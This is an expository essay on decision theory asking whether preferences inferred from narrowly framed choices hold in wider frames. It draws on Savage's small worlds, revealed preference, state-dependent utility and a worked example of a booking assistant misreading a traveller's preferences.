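# Can preferences inferred from narrowly framed choices be trusted outside that frame?

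## Choices, frames and inferred preferences

Economists, psychologists and designers of AI systems often infer what people want from what they choose. Most of the choices they can observe are small. A shopper picks from one shelf, or a volunteer in an experiment picks between two gambles, without considering the rest of their life. Decision theorists, who study how people choose and how they should, have long had trouble saying when a preference inferred from such a choice still holds once the person takes more into account. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage built one of the best-known theories of rational choice under uncertainty, but admitted that he found it hard to say how people isolate small decisions from larger ones, or what justifies them in doing so.

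Suppose a traveller has to be at a meeting in another city early on Tuesday. She opens a booking site whose default filter hides every flight with a connection. The page lists three flights for Monday, at £90, £120 and £150, and she books the cheapest. A software assistant that tracks her bookings infers that she cares only about price, and from then on buys her the cheapest ticket it can find.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used "decision frame" for a chooser's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. A frame in this sense, with the chooser's other decisions added to it, can be narrow in four ways, and the traveller's was narrow in all of them. It lacked options: there was also a £60 flight with an eleven-hour layover, which she would have refused. It lacked circumstances, because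 she gave no thought to delays. The £90 flight is the last of the day, and if fog grounds it she misses the meeting. The page described each outcome by its fare alone, leaving out luggage, legroom and the hour of landing. And she chose the flight without thinking about the hotel. The evening flight lands after the desk at her usual hotel has closed, so she will need another one that costs £50 more. Flight and hotel together then cost her £20 more than if she had flown in the afternoon for £120. A traveller who really did care only about price, and who had thought of the hotel, would have taken the afternoon flight. (Making each decision as if it were the only one goes by the name of narrow bracketing.)

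### From a choice to a preference

Preferences are harder to observe than choices, which are actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". People have many preferences they could never act on, such as preferring to win one lottery prize over another.

Economists link choices to preferences through the idea of revealed preference, which follows a 1938 proposal by Paul Samuelson. A person who chooses x when y is also available reveals a preference for x over y. By that rule, the traveller has revealed that she prefers the £90 flight to the other two on the page. She has revealed nothing about the flight with the layover or about her reasons, so the assistant's conclusion goes well beyond what the rule supports.

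Even the modest inference requires that the traveller considered the options she turned down. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the case of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item on it. She may prefer an unseen item on page two, in which case inferring that she prefers the item she chose gets her preference backwards. The paper also shows that an observer can still infer some preferences under an added assumption. Suppose that a person picks the best of what she notices, and that withdrawing something she has not noticed does not change what she notices. If the site withdraws the £150 flight and the traveller switches from the £90 flight to the £120 one, she must have noticed the £150 flight and preferred the £90 flight to it. The observer can infer this only because her choice changed, and so learns less about someone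 whose choices stay the same.

She must also have known what she was choosing. If she took the £90 flight believing that it left at noon, her choice is no evidence that she likes flying in the evening. Philosophers have raised this point against the view that a preference is only the ranking implicit in a person's choices, a view that Hausman (2012) attributes to many economists and rejects. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must consult beliefs to describe the options a person is choosing between, but argues that they can still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. Whether a preference is a pattern in behaviour or a state of mind that affects behaviour makes little practical difference to the assistant, because it has seen only one choice.

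The chooser may also have had no preference and just taken one of the options. Savage suggested testing for this by adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either option and seeing whether the choice follows the bonus. He conceded that the test begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what the chooser would count as a small bonus.

An observer who has seen many choices can check whether they are consistent. Someone who picks a £90 flight when a £120 flight is on offer should not, on another day, pick the £120 flight from a page that has both. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and the strong axiom extends it to chains of choices. Afriat's theorem of 1967 gives an exact test of this kind for consumers' purchases. Some continuous and increasing utility function (a numerical score that is higher for whatever the person prefers) fits the data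 if and only if the data contain no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict preference in it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys extensions of the theorem. The theorem is a strong result about choices already observed, but it helps much less in predicting the next one. A single purchase cannot form a cycle, so many utility functions fit it, including many on which the traveller hates connections. More data would rule out some of these functions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, the space of prices and goods is so large that social scientists cannot hope to observe choices from every set that matters.

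### States, acts and consequences

Fog brings in uncertainty, and for that the standard vocabulary is Savage's. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Here are two of the traveller's acts, with the hotel left aside:

| Act | Clear evening | Fog in the evening |
|---|---|---|
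| Take the £90 evening flight | Reaches the meeting, £90 poorer | Misses the meeting, £90 poorer |
| Take the £120 afternoon flight | Reaches the meeting, £120 poorer | Reaches the meeting, £120 poorer |

The tickets themselves appear on the left, among the acts. Savage illustrated why with someone who can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit before a picnic. She prefers the suit but would change her mind if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. If owning the suit were a consequence, its value would change with the state of the world. Savage therefore treated buying the suit as an act, with consequences such as a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket and no use for it.

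Expected utility theory gives each consequence a utility and each state a probability. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible consequence by its probability and adds up the results. A rational person, on this theory, takes the act with the highest total. Suppose the traveller puts the utility of reaching the meeting for £90 at 100, of reaching it for £120 at 97, and of missing it at 0, and gives fog a probability of 5 per cent. Then:

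- evening flight: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95
- afternoon flight: 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 97 = 97

She should fly in the afternoon. If she put the chance of fog at 2 per cent, the evening flight would score 98 and be the better choice. The two flights tie at 3 per cent.

The assistant has to work backwards from her choice to the probability and utilities behind it. Let *p* be the probability she gives to fog and *m* the utility she gives to missing the meeting, and keep the other two utilities as they are. Her choice of the evening flight shows that 100(1 − *p*) + *mp* is at least 97, or *p*(100 − *m*) ≤ 3. This holds for a traveller who dreads missing the meeting but thinks fog nearly impossible, and also for one who thinks fog as likely as not but hardly minds missing the meeting (*m* = 96, say). The assistant cannot tell from one booking which of the two she is, yet if a forecast put the chance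 of fog at one in five, the first traveller would switch to the afternoon flight and the second would stay on the evening one.

Savage proved that a rich enough set of preferences, if it satisfies his postulates, separates probabilities from utilities. His method requires the chooser to evaluate constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, use a flight to show why this is a problem. The chooser must evaluate arriving by plane at a certain hour even in the state where the airline has cancelled the plane. They prove that for acts with finitely many consequences, the theory needs only two constant acts, provided the chooser prefers one to the other. This greatly reduces the requirement, but an observer still needs far more than a record of bookings to separate probabilities from utilities.

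### Small worlds and the grand world

The table is still a simplification, since it includes two kinds of weather but leaves out strikes, illnesses and second thoughts about the job. The grand world is the idealized problem that includes everything the chooser cares about. Taken literally, it contains a single decision about how to live, which a person makes once after considering every possible state. Later choices are part of the plan, so "take the evening flight" splits into options such as "take the evening flight and the more expensive hotel" and "take the evening flight and sleep at the airport". Savage found the idea stimulating but called it "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on real people, remarking that nobody can plan even a picnic that way.

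In practice, people use a small world, a simplified problem that ignores some of the distinctions drawn in the grand world. Savage illustrated it with a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, which gives 4,096 possible states. Someone interested only in the one brown egg needs just two. The state "the brown egg is rotten" then covers 2,048 states of the grand world, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs.

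Consequences become coarser as well. Savage's character Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible will be worth its fragility only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want no car at all if he expected illness in the family to bring on a financial emergency. The three options seem to be sure things, but in the grand world each is an act whose result still depends on the state. Savage built this into his definition of a small world, which sorts the grand world's states into groups. A small-world act assigns a consequence to each group, and that consequence is itself a grand-world act. The true state therefore determines the group, the grand-world act assigned to it and what that act yields, so every small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act.

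Savage's small world does not distinguish foggy evenings from clear ones, but it includes both. A traveller who thinks of the evening ticket as something that usually gets her there has already allowed for fog, so her preference reflects that risk. Another traveller might book the same ticket without ever having thought of fog, and her preference would include no such allowance. In *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Modica (1991) took real choosers to be closer to the second traveller. He held that they are unaware of some distinctions, rather than neglecting ones they could have drawn, and that they suspect they have missed something. If he is right, an observer cannot assume that a person's small world summarises a larger one that she has in mind.

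Later writers have used the term "small world" differently. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) calls a world small if the chooser can work through in advance the implications of everything she might learn. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) uses the term for a learning situation whose structure is fully known. Both uses concern how much the chooser can foresee, whereas Savage's definition concerns which distinctions she draws.

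### What it means to carry over

An inference about a person from a narrowly framed choice holds in a wider frame if it is still true of her when she takes the wider frame into account. The inference may be about how she ranks the options, how strong her preference is, or what she believes, and one of these inferences can hold in the wider frame even if another doesn't.

The ranking carries over if she would still prefer the £90 flight to the £120 flight once the hotel is included. This is small-world consistency, which requires a person to rank acts in the simplified problem as she would in the detailed one. If she goes by price, the hotel reverses her ranking. If the late hotel had cost only £20 more than her usual one, her saving would have fallen from £30 to £10, but her ranking would have stayed the same.

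The strength of a preference is the gap in utility between the options. Choices among sure things cannot determine it because, as Savage explains, any rescaling of the utilities that keeps their order fits such choices equally well. Choices among gambles determine everything except the zero and the unit of the scale, so the gaps can be compared. In the worked example, missing the meeting after paying £90 lowers utility by 100, and paying an extra £30 lowers it by 3. Strength of preference carries over to the wider frame if the ratio between such gaps stays the same.

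Beliefs carry over if the probability the observer infers for fog equals the total probability the traveller gives to all the wider frame's detailed states that include fog. Savage found that this can fail even in a small world that satisfies all his postulates.

Suppose the assistant books the £60 flight with the eleven-hour layover and the traveller is furious. One possible explanation is that she flies this route often and knows that the £90 flight is the evening one, which lets her finish the working day at home. If so, the assistant was wrong about her preferences even among the three flights on the original page, because she would have bought the evening flight even at £120. More bookings from similar pages would reveal the mistake once the evening flight was no longer the cheapest.

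Or perhaps she does always choose by price among nonstop flights, but would never sit through a layover to save £30. Then the assistant was right only inside the frame. A thousand bookings from the same filtered page would not have helped, because the page never offered her a connection.

She may also have had no settled view about fares until a page showing only fares led her to form one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a school of thought which holds that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them, and that how the question is put influences the result. The other items on a menu can also influence preferences, which economists call menu dependence. The best-known evidence on wording comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who asked about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 respondents, 72 per cent preferred a programme that would save 200 people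 for certain to a gamble that would save the same number on average. Of 155 other people who read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain one. The answers were hypothetical, and because different people saw the two versions, the figures do not show that any one person reversed their preference. Still, chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

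If the traveller is like that, she had no earlier preference for the assistant to get wrong, and more bookings from the same page would only increase its confidence in the preference it inferred. An observer would have to show her the same three flights again, with something other than the fare in large type, to distinguish her from someone who has always shopped on price.

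## How a simplified decision problem can give the wrong probabilities

An observer can predict every choice a person makes inside a frame and still be wrong about what she believes. Suppose the traveller's airline runs a promotion on evenings when the weather is doubtful. Passengers choose between tickets that pay out if fog grounds the last flight and tickets that pay out if it doesn't. Winnings come as credit to spend at the airport that night. The traveller thinks fog is as likely as not. If fog strands her, she will need dinner and breakfast, so a unit of credit is worth 2 to her, compared with 1 on a clear evening. Assume that each further unit is worth as much as the one before.

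A ticket that pays *a* units in fog and *b* units in clear weather then has an expected utility of ½ × 2*a* + ½ × *b*, which is *a* + *b*/2. She prefers three units in fog (expected utility 3) to five units in clear weather (expected utility 2.5).

Her software assistant infers her probabilities from these choices, assuming that a unit of credit is worth the same to her whatever the weather. Since she always treats one unit in fog as equal to two in clear weather, it infers that she thinks fog is twice as likely as clear weather and puts her probability for fog at 2/3. It also gives each unit a utility of 1.5, which is the true average. For the two tickets above it calculates 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and 1/3 × 7.5 = 2.5, the same totals as hers. The totals will agree for any other ticket too, since 2/3 × 1.5*a* + 1/3 × 1.5*b* is again *a* + *b*/2, so no choice among tickets paid in credit can reveal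 the mistake.

The assistant's wrong probabilities can lose her money on cash bets. Suppose a pound in her bank account is worth as much to her in fog as in clear weather. A ticket that pays £1 in fog is then worth 50p to her, but the assistant would price it at about 67p. If it bought such tickets for her at 60p, she would lose an average of 10p on each, by her own probabilities.

New information exposes the assistant's mistake only if it replaces her odds on fog instead of multiplying them. Suppose she notices a damp stillness in the air that she considers three times as likely before fog as before a clear evening. Her odds on fog go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the assistant's go from 2:1 to 6:1. Because credit is worth twice as much to her in fog, she will now give up six units in clear weather for one in fog, just as the assistant expects. But suppose instead that she believes a forecast that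 puts the chance of fog at one in five. A unit in fog is then worth half a unit in clear weather to her (0.2 × 2 against 0.8 × 1), while the assistant, using the same forecast, expects a quarter.

### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage set out the general problem in section 5.5 of his book. A prize in one of his small worlds is an act in the grand world. For example, the tickets list airport credit as a fixed reward, but what the traveller gets from it depends on the fog. Savage made small-world consistency part of the definition and asked whether the small world would then also give the right probabilities.

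He called a small world completely satisfactory, or a "microcosm", if it satisfies his seven postulates, gives every event the same probability as the grand world does, and gives every prize a utility equal to its expected utility there. A "pseudo-microcosm" only has to satisfy the postulates. Every microcosm is therefore also a pseudo-microcosm, but a pseudo-microcosm that is not a microcosm gives some event the wrong probability or some prize the wrong utility. We cannot tell from a person's small-world preferences alone which kind we have.

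Savage could write down the probability that a pseudo-microcosm yields. Let *P*(*B*) be the true probability of an event *B*, meaning the one the person gives it in the grand world, and let *g* and *h* be two prizes, of which *h* is better on average. The small-world probability is

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) ÷ E(*h* − *g*),

where E(*h* − *g*) is the average advantage of *h* over *g*, and E(*h* − *g* | *B*) is its average advantage if *B* happens. In the traveller's case *g* is nothing and *h* is a unit of credit. The advantage is 2 in fog and 1.5 on average, so *Q* is ½ × 2 ÷ 1.5, or 2/3. The utilities, on the other hand, come out right in every pseudo-microcosm, a result he found somewhat surprising. In the terms used earlier, the ranking and the strength of her preferences carry over to the grand world, and her beliefs do not.

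The traveller's two kinds of weather do not quite make a pseudo-microcosm, because the postulates require infinitely many states. Savage used a square with sides of length 1 instead. Each point (*x*, *y*) is a grand-world state, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world ignores *y*, so its states are vertical lines. The prizes are nothing at all and a finite number of multiples of a single prize *h*, which always has some positive value but may be worth more at some points than at others. Preferences among bets on the vertical lines then yield a probability density at *x* of

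*q*(*x*) = (average of *h* along the line at *x*) ÷ (average of *h* over the whole square).

The true density is 1 everywhere, so the small world is a microcosm only if *h* has the same average on every line. If *h* is 2 on the left half of the square and 1 on the right, the left half gets a probability of 2/3, the same as fog did. If *h* is 1 + *x*, which rises steadily from left to right, the right half gets 7/12. But if *h* is 2*y*, its average is 1 on every line and all the probabilities are correct, even though the prize's value ranges from 0 to 2 and depends only on *y*, which the small world leaves out.

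The bad cases satisfy Savage's postulates just as the good one does. His third postulate requires, roughly, that if a person prefers one prize to another, she still prefers it given any event she thinks possible. This holds because more of *h* is better at every point. His fourth requires that the event she would rather bet on doesn't change with the prize at stake. This holds because every prize is a multiple of the same *h*.

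A small world gives the right probabilities if the expected value of *h*, given the small-world state, is the same in every such state. Savage stated this condition in terms of any two prizes, whose expected difference must be the same given any small-world event as it is overall. In a pseudo-microcosm, two prizes of truly constant and unequal value would be enough to guarantee this. He conceded that nobody could verify the condition without taking the grand world much too seriously, and a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had convinced him that even using the idea of a grand-world consequence meant doing so. He thought the chance of being misled was remote, but called his failure to find a usable test "ground for caution".

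Savage gave lotteries as an example of a safe case. The number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the lottery, so a car or a thousand dollars is worth the same to the winner whichever number comes up. The convertible would be a suitable prize for Jones in a lottery, but not in a bet on whether he will get his long holiday. He would have more use for the car if he did, so his bets would make him look too confident of going. Observers seldom need bets to learn what someone believes about a numbered ticket. They are more likely to want to know what people believe about illness, prices or elections, and these often affect what the prize is worth, so the chance of being misled seems much less remote than Savage supposed.

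### Dollars and yen

Even money need not have a constant value, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* with an example using two currencies. Their agent is uncertain whether a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. The agent is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays a dollar only if a particular one of these rates occurs. An observer who treats a dollar as worth the same at every rate infers a probability of 1/3 for each rate.

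Another observer offers the same agent tickets that pay in yen. A hundred yen buys a dollar at the first rate but only 67 cents at the third, so the agent prefers a yen ticket on the first rate. The average value of ¥100 is (1 + 0.80 + 0.667) ÷ 3, or about $0.822. Dividing each rate's share of the total by that average gives the probabilities that the second observer infers by treating the yen as constant:

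| Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Value of ¥100 | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .3333 | $1.00 | .3333 × 1.00 ÷ .822 = .4054 |
| 125 | .3333 | $0.80 | .3333 × 0.80 ÷ .822 = .3243 |
| 150 | .3333 | $0.67 | .3333 × 0.667 ÷ .822 = .2703 |

The agent is perfectly consistent throughout. The observers disagree because each has made a different assumption about which currency holds its value.

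Bets that mix the two currencies don't reveal which probabilities a person holds. One person might give each rate a probability of 1/3 and value a dollar equally at all of them, while another has the probabilities in the last column and values a yen equally at all of them. Both would be indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 150 and one that pays ¥100 if the rate is 100. The first person values each ticket at a third of a dollar. The second values them at .2703 × 150 = 40.5 yen and .4054 × 100 = 40.5 yen. They will also agree about every other combination of dollars and yen, though they have different beliefs.

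An observer who offered both currencies would at least notice a problem. The agent would prefer ¥110 to a dollar at the first exchange rate and a dollar to ¥110 at the second, which violates Savage's third postulate if dollars and yen are both treated as constant prizes. The observer could infer that at least one currency varies in value, but would have to know something about the agent's life to tell which. Dollars are probably the steadier prize for somebody who lives and shops in Ohio, and yen for somebody in Osaka. Neither may be steady for an importer who earns in one currency and spends in the other.

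Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane concluded that a probability inferred from preferences is unique only once we choose which acts count as constant. They argued that Savage's problem was another case of two representations of the same preferences treating different acts as constant, and that he was wrong to attribute it to the smallness of small worlds.

If they are right, a small world with a steady prize should give correct probabilities, however much else it leaves out, and adding detail to the states should not help when the prize is unsteady. Both are true. The square with *h* = 2*y* is a small world that leaves out half of each state's description, yet all its probabilities are correct. In the currency example, if we split each exchange rate by the weather in Tokyo, the winner of the next election and anything else that has no effect on what a yen will buy, the yen probabilities of the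 finer states will still add up to .4054, .3243 and .2703.

The small size of the decision problem does contribute to the mistake. The assistant treated the credit as a prize because the tickets listed it as one. A fuller description of the outcomes would have shown "a hot dinner on a night stuck at the airport" in one column and "a magazine for the flight" in the other, and the assistant would have had no reason to treat the two as equal. A wider frame can therefore fix the problem if it describes more fully what the prizes bring, but listing more circumstances is not enough.

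### When the person cares about the event

A prize has state-dependent utility if its utility depends on which state turns out to be true. The standard example goes back to letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. In the version in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Suppose he thinks the probability that she will be cured is one half.

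If her death would leave him so downhearted that any sum of money was worth half as much to him, his bets would suggest a probability of 2/3 that she will live. If it would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would not care how large a payment he received if she died, and the theorist would conclude that he is certain she will live. In both cases, his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

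Baccelli describes two other husbands whose bets would reveal that the value they place on money depends on whether their wives live. One would become more cautious about money as a widower (his utility for a sum *x* would change from *x* to its square root). Suppose he can bet either on his wife's death, which has probability 0.5, or on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 he bets on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9 he bets on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3. His apparent beliefs change with the stakes, which violates the fourth postulate. The other husband, if widowed, would renounce the world and prefer less money to more, which violates the third. Violations of these postulates can therefore reveal a change in how a husband ranks prizes or takes risks, but not a change of scale that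 affects all prizes alike.

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that one can replace *p*(*s*) with any other positive probability *q*(*s*), so long as one also multiplies the utility of every prize in that state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). The product of probability and utility stays the same, and so does every choice. The traveller's preferences fix only these products for a unit of credit, which are 1 in fog and ½ in clear weather. A probability of ½ for fog fits if a unit is worth 2 in fog and 1 in clear weather, and a probability of 2/3 fits if it is always worth 1.5. A probability of 1/10 also fits, if a unit is worth 10 in fog and 5/9 in clear weather. One could even assign the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates, whatever they choose.

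These substitutions undermine inferences about utilities much less than inferences about probabilities. Baccelli notes that they all preserve a person's ranking of prizes, and of the gaps between prizes, within each state that affects her choices. An observer who only wants to predict more bets of the same sort can use the products of probability and utility without separating them, but Mrs Smith needs to separate them because she wants to know what her husband believes.

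Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as quoted in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023). He proposed describing the consequences more fully, so that Mr Smith wins "£50 and my wife is alive" or "£50 and my wife is dead". But one constant act would then have to yield "£50 and my wife is alive" even in states in which she has died, which is the same problem as with the cancelled flight. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, consider avoiding impossible acts by replacing every outcome with a sum of money of equal value, but object that this is artificial and gives up the theory's main attraction, its ability to deal with things other than money.

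### Choosing between states

Another remedy is to measure separately how much each prize is worth in each state. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed asking people to compare what they called prize-state lotteries, which assign probabilities to combinations of prize and state. The simplest offer one prize in one state for certain. Suppose the traveller says that a clear evening with no credit would be as good as a foggy one with five units, and that a clear evening with two units would be as good as a foggy one with six. Two extra units in clear weather are worth as much to her as one extra unit in fog, so a unit must be worth twice as much in fog. Her beliefs about the weather don't affect these answers, because each alternative specifies the weather. In her real bets, she treated one unit in fog as equal to two in clear weather.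 The difference in value fully explains that ratio, so she must think fog and clear weather equally likely.

The questions generally involve lotteries, because choices between sure outcomes don't determine how strong a preference is. Karni and Schmeidler assume that people rank prize-state lotteries by expected utility. To connect the hypothetical answers to real choices, they also assume, roughly, that when two options differ in only one state, a person ranks them the same way in both settings. From these assumptions they prove that the probability is unique, provided that in every state the person prefers some prize to another. The devastated husband doesn't meet this condition, so the method can't measure his belief. But as Baccelli points out, it can show that he avoids bets on his wife's death because he wouldn't care about the winnings, rather than because he thinks her death impossible.

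Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) developed the idea in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, using the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Karni and Mongin (2000) point out in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that this version does not guarantee a unique answer, because the choice of hypothetical distribution is arbitrary, while the version with prize-state lotteries does guarantee one. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem for hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. Their theorem does not assume that any prize has a constant value.

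It is doubtful whether anyone can observe such preferences. Karni and Schmeidler discuss a football fan who must choose between going to an open stadium and watching at home. He can sensibly say in advance what he would do if the forecast gave a 15 per cent chance of rain, and an observer could wait for such a forecast and see whether he does it. But he must also compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home while the sun shines, and they admit that it is hard to imagine a real situation in which he would face that choice. They reply that people do sometimes choose between different probabilities of the same state. For example, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes his chances of living to a given age.

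That reply helps only with events the person can influence. The traveller can choose a safer way to travel, but she can't influence the weather, and Mr Smith can't influence whether his wife survives. Baccelli sorts the hypothetical comparisons by the probabilities they assign to the states. If both lotteries match what the person believes, a preference between them is an ordinary choice. If they share some other set of probabilities, it is a choice the person would make with different beliefs. But if the two lotteries conflict, as "£100 and she lives" conflicts with "nothing and she dies", the choice is impossible, since nobody acts on two incompatible sets of beliefs at once. The method needs comparisons of this last kind. Baccelli concludes that economists must either give up identifying the beliefs of people who can't influence the events or accept evidence about preferences that goes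 beyond choices.

With the indirect method, an observer asks people only about what they want and relies on their real bets for the rest, so the resulting probability is tied to how they act. That is its one advantage over asking them how likely they think fog is, which may seem simpler once the observer accepts what they say about impossible choices. The method's accuracy still depends on whether people can judge how much a free dinner would mean to them in circumstances they are not in, and the theorems assume that they can.

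Several economists have tried to stay closer to real choices. According to Tsakas, one proposal by Karni is to raise the stakes until they far outweigh any fixed benefit or loss the person gets from the event itself, which requires enormous or hypothetical payments. Jacques Drèze uses cases where people can influence the event, so his method doesn't cover events that have already happened. Jay Lu studies how choices change as the observer supplies information, which may require a great deal of data.

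Tsakas suggests offering bets on something connected to the event instead of on the event itself. He imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, it implies only 82 per cent. Now suppose that he is in a trial that gives him a 50 per cent chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise a placebo. She cares whether he recovers but, once that is settled, has no reason to care which he was given. An observer can therefore offer her some bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within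 each set of bets his health is fixed, so the changing value of money no longer distorts the odds.

Suppose the first set of bets shows that she puts the chance that he had the drug at 60 per cent if he recovered, and the second set shows that she puts it at 20 per cent if he didn't. Let *r* be her overall probability that he recovers. She knows that the chance he had the drug is one half, so 0.6*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.5, which gives *r* = 0.75. If he recovered, she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 40 per cent, so her probability that he had the placebo and recovered is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Since the chance of the placebo is also one half, her probability that he recovers without the drug is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent, which is what the observer wanted to know.

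The method avoids impossible choices but needs a suitable proxy. If she thought the drug made no difference to his recovery, both sets of bets would give 50 per cent and the equation would hold for any *r*. The method also assumes that she accepts the stated odds of getting the drug and doesn't care about the drug for its own sake. The second assumption would be false if she feared its side effects. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which lets a researcher replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. Here, it is easier to believe that she doesn't mind which pill he took than that money means the same to her whether or not he recovers.

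## Whether small decisions must agree with the larger decision they belong to

On the booking page, the traveller preferred the £90 flight to the £120 one, but she prefers the £120 flight once she counts the extra £50 she would spend on a hotel with the cheaper flight. Savage defined a small world as a simplified decision whose preferences agree with those in the larger decision, which rules out such reversals. The simplifications real people use may not meet that condition. Consistency can also be treated as a norm, and by that norm the traveller's first ranking was an understandable mistake.

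If the ranking was a mistake, her software assistant should disregard it and try to work out what she would prefer if she took the hotel into account. If it wasn't, she has a different preference in each frame, and the assistant needs to know which frame she would want it to use.

### The case for agreement

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give two reasons for judging a choice by its most detailed description. They were writing about theories of choice whose advice depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. The first reason has four steps:

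1. What people ultimately value are outcomes described in full. The traveller doesn't care about a ticket as such. She cares about getting to her meeting with some money left and a night's sleep behind her.
2. A theory of choice should help people get what they value, so the problem they ultimately need to solve is the one with fully described outcomes.
3. A small problem is a model of that full problem.
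4. A model that ranks the options differently from the full problem is a bad model.

So a ranking is mistaken if further detail would overturn it. The second reason doesn't depend on where value lies. A description of a decision should include everything relevant to the person making it. A detail is relevant if it may change the decision, so the hotel was relevant.

Neither reason implies that the traveller should have thought about her whole life before booking. The norm concerns whether her ranking was right, and she could have got it wrong even after taking all reasonable care.

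Expected utility theory at least makes agreement possible. In the worked example, reaching the meeting on the evening flight had a utility of 100. Suppose this covers two finer outcomes: nine times in ten her suitcase arrives with her (utility 101), and otherwise the airline loses it (utility 91). The average is 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 91 = 100, so the evening flight scores 95 whether or not she lists the suitcase separately. This property is called partition invariance, which means that grouping detailed outcomes into coarser ones doesn't change the result. She can rely on it only if 100 really is the average. If she wrote down the figure without thinking of the hotel, her oversight will carry through to the ranking.

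According to Thoma and Weisberg, the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 formulation of expected utility theory has this property. Joyce held that a preference between coarsely described options should agree with the preferences the person would have between finer descriptions of them. He also wanted the theory to apply to the coarse problems themselves. According to Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce criticised David Lewis's theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause, for not covering the simplified problems people actually have to solve. Lewis's theory requires a chooser to consider complete hypotheses about how everything she cares about depends on what she does, and people don't have such hypotheses when they book a flight.

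### Comparing a small world with the grand one

Savage contrasted two proverbs. To "look before you leap" is to make a single plan that covers every contingency, and to "cross that bridge when you come to it" is to decide as you go. Since nobody can plan a whole life, he thought people had to do the second, which he understood as confining their attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap within it. He hoped that some of these isolated decisions would "recapitulate in microcosm" the workings of the grand decision about how to live a whole life, which he said he wrote about "tongue in cheek".

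He admitted that nobody could really apply his test, which concerned probabilities, and rankings are no easier to check. The traveller could compare her ranking of the flights with her grand-world ranking only if she already had the grand-world ranking, and then she would not need the small world.

Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that people have no grand-world ranking to find. A complete description of a state would answer every question about the past, present and future of the world, so it would be too complex for a human being to think about. People therefore have no beliefs about complete states and no preferences among complete acts. Asking someone for such a preference is like asking her which of two sounds is more pleasant when both are too high for her to hear. The grand decision differs from chess, where the rules settle which strategy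 is best even if no one can compute it. The person's own beliefs and desires would have to settle what is best in the grand decision, and they don't cover complete states or acts.

A defender of the norm could reply that a description needn't be complete, only detailed enough that adding more would change nothing. Kim tests this idea with the example of Carl, who could spend a small inheritance on snorkelling in the Maldives, or invest it and, if he does well, afford to climb Everest. At first Carl considers only whether the investment will succeed. Thinking about the stock market then makes him less confident that it will. He also realises that he might go to Everest and not reach the summit, which he might like less than not going at all. The thought of failing changes how he weighs success against adventure. New considerations can affect any decision in these ways, so Kim concludes that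 no model simple enough to grasp is safe from revision.

The argument shows only that further thought could overturn any preference, not that it would. Thinking of the stock market need not change Carl's estimate if he had already allowed for bad years. If he dislikes the cold and has only ever half wanted to see Everest, he would probably still choose the Maldives however long he thought about the summit.

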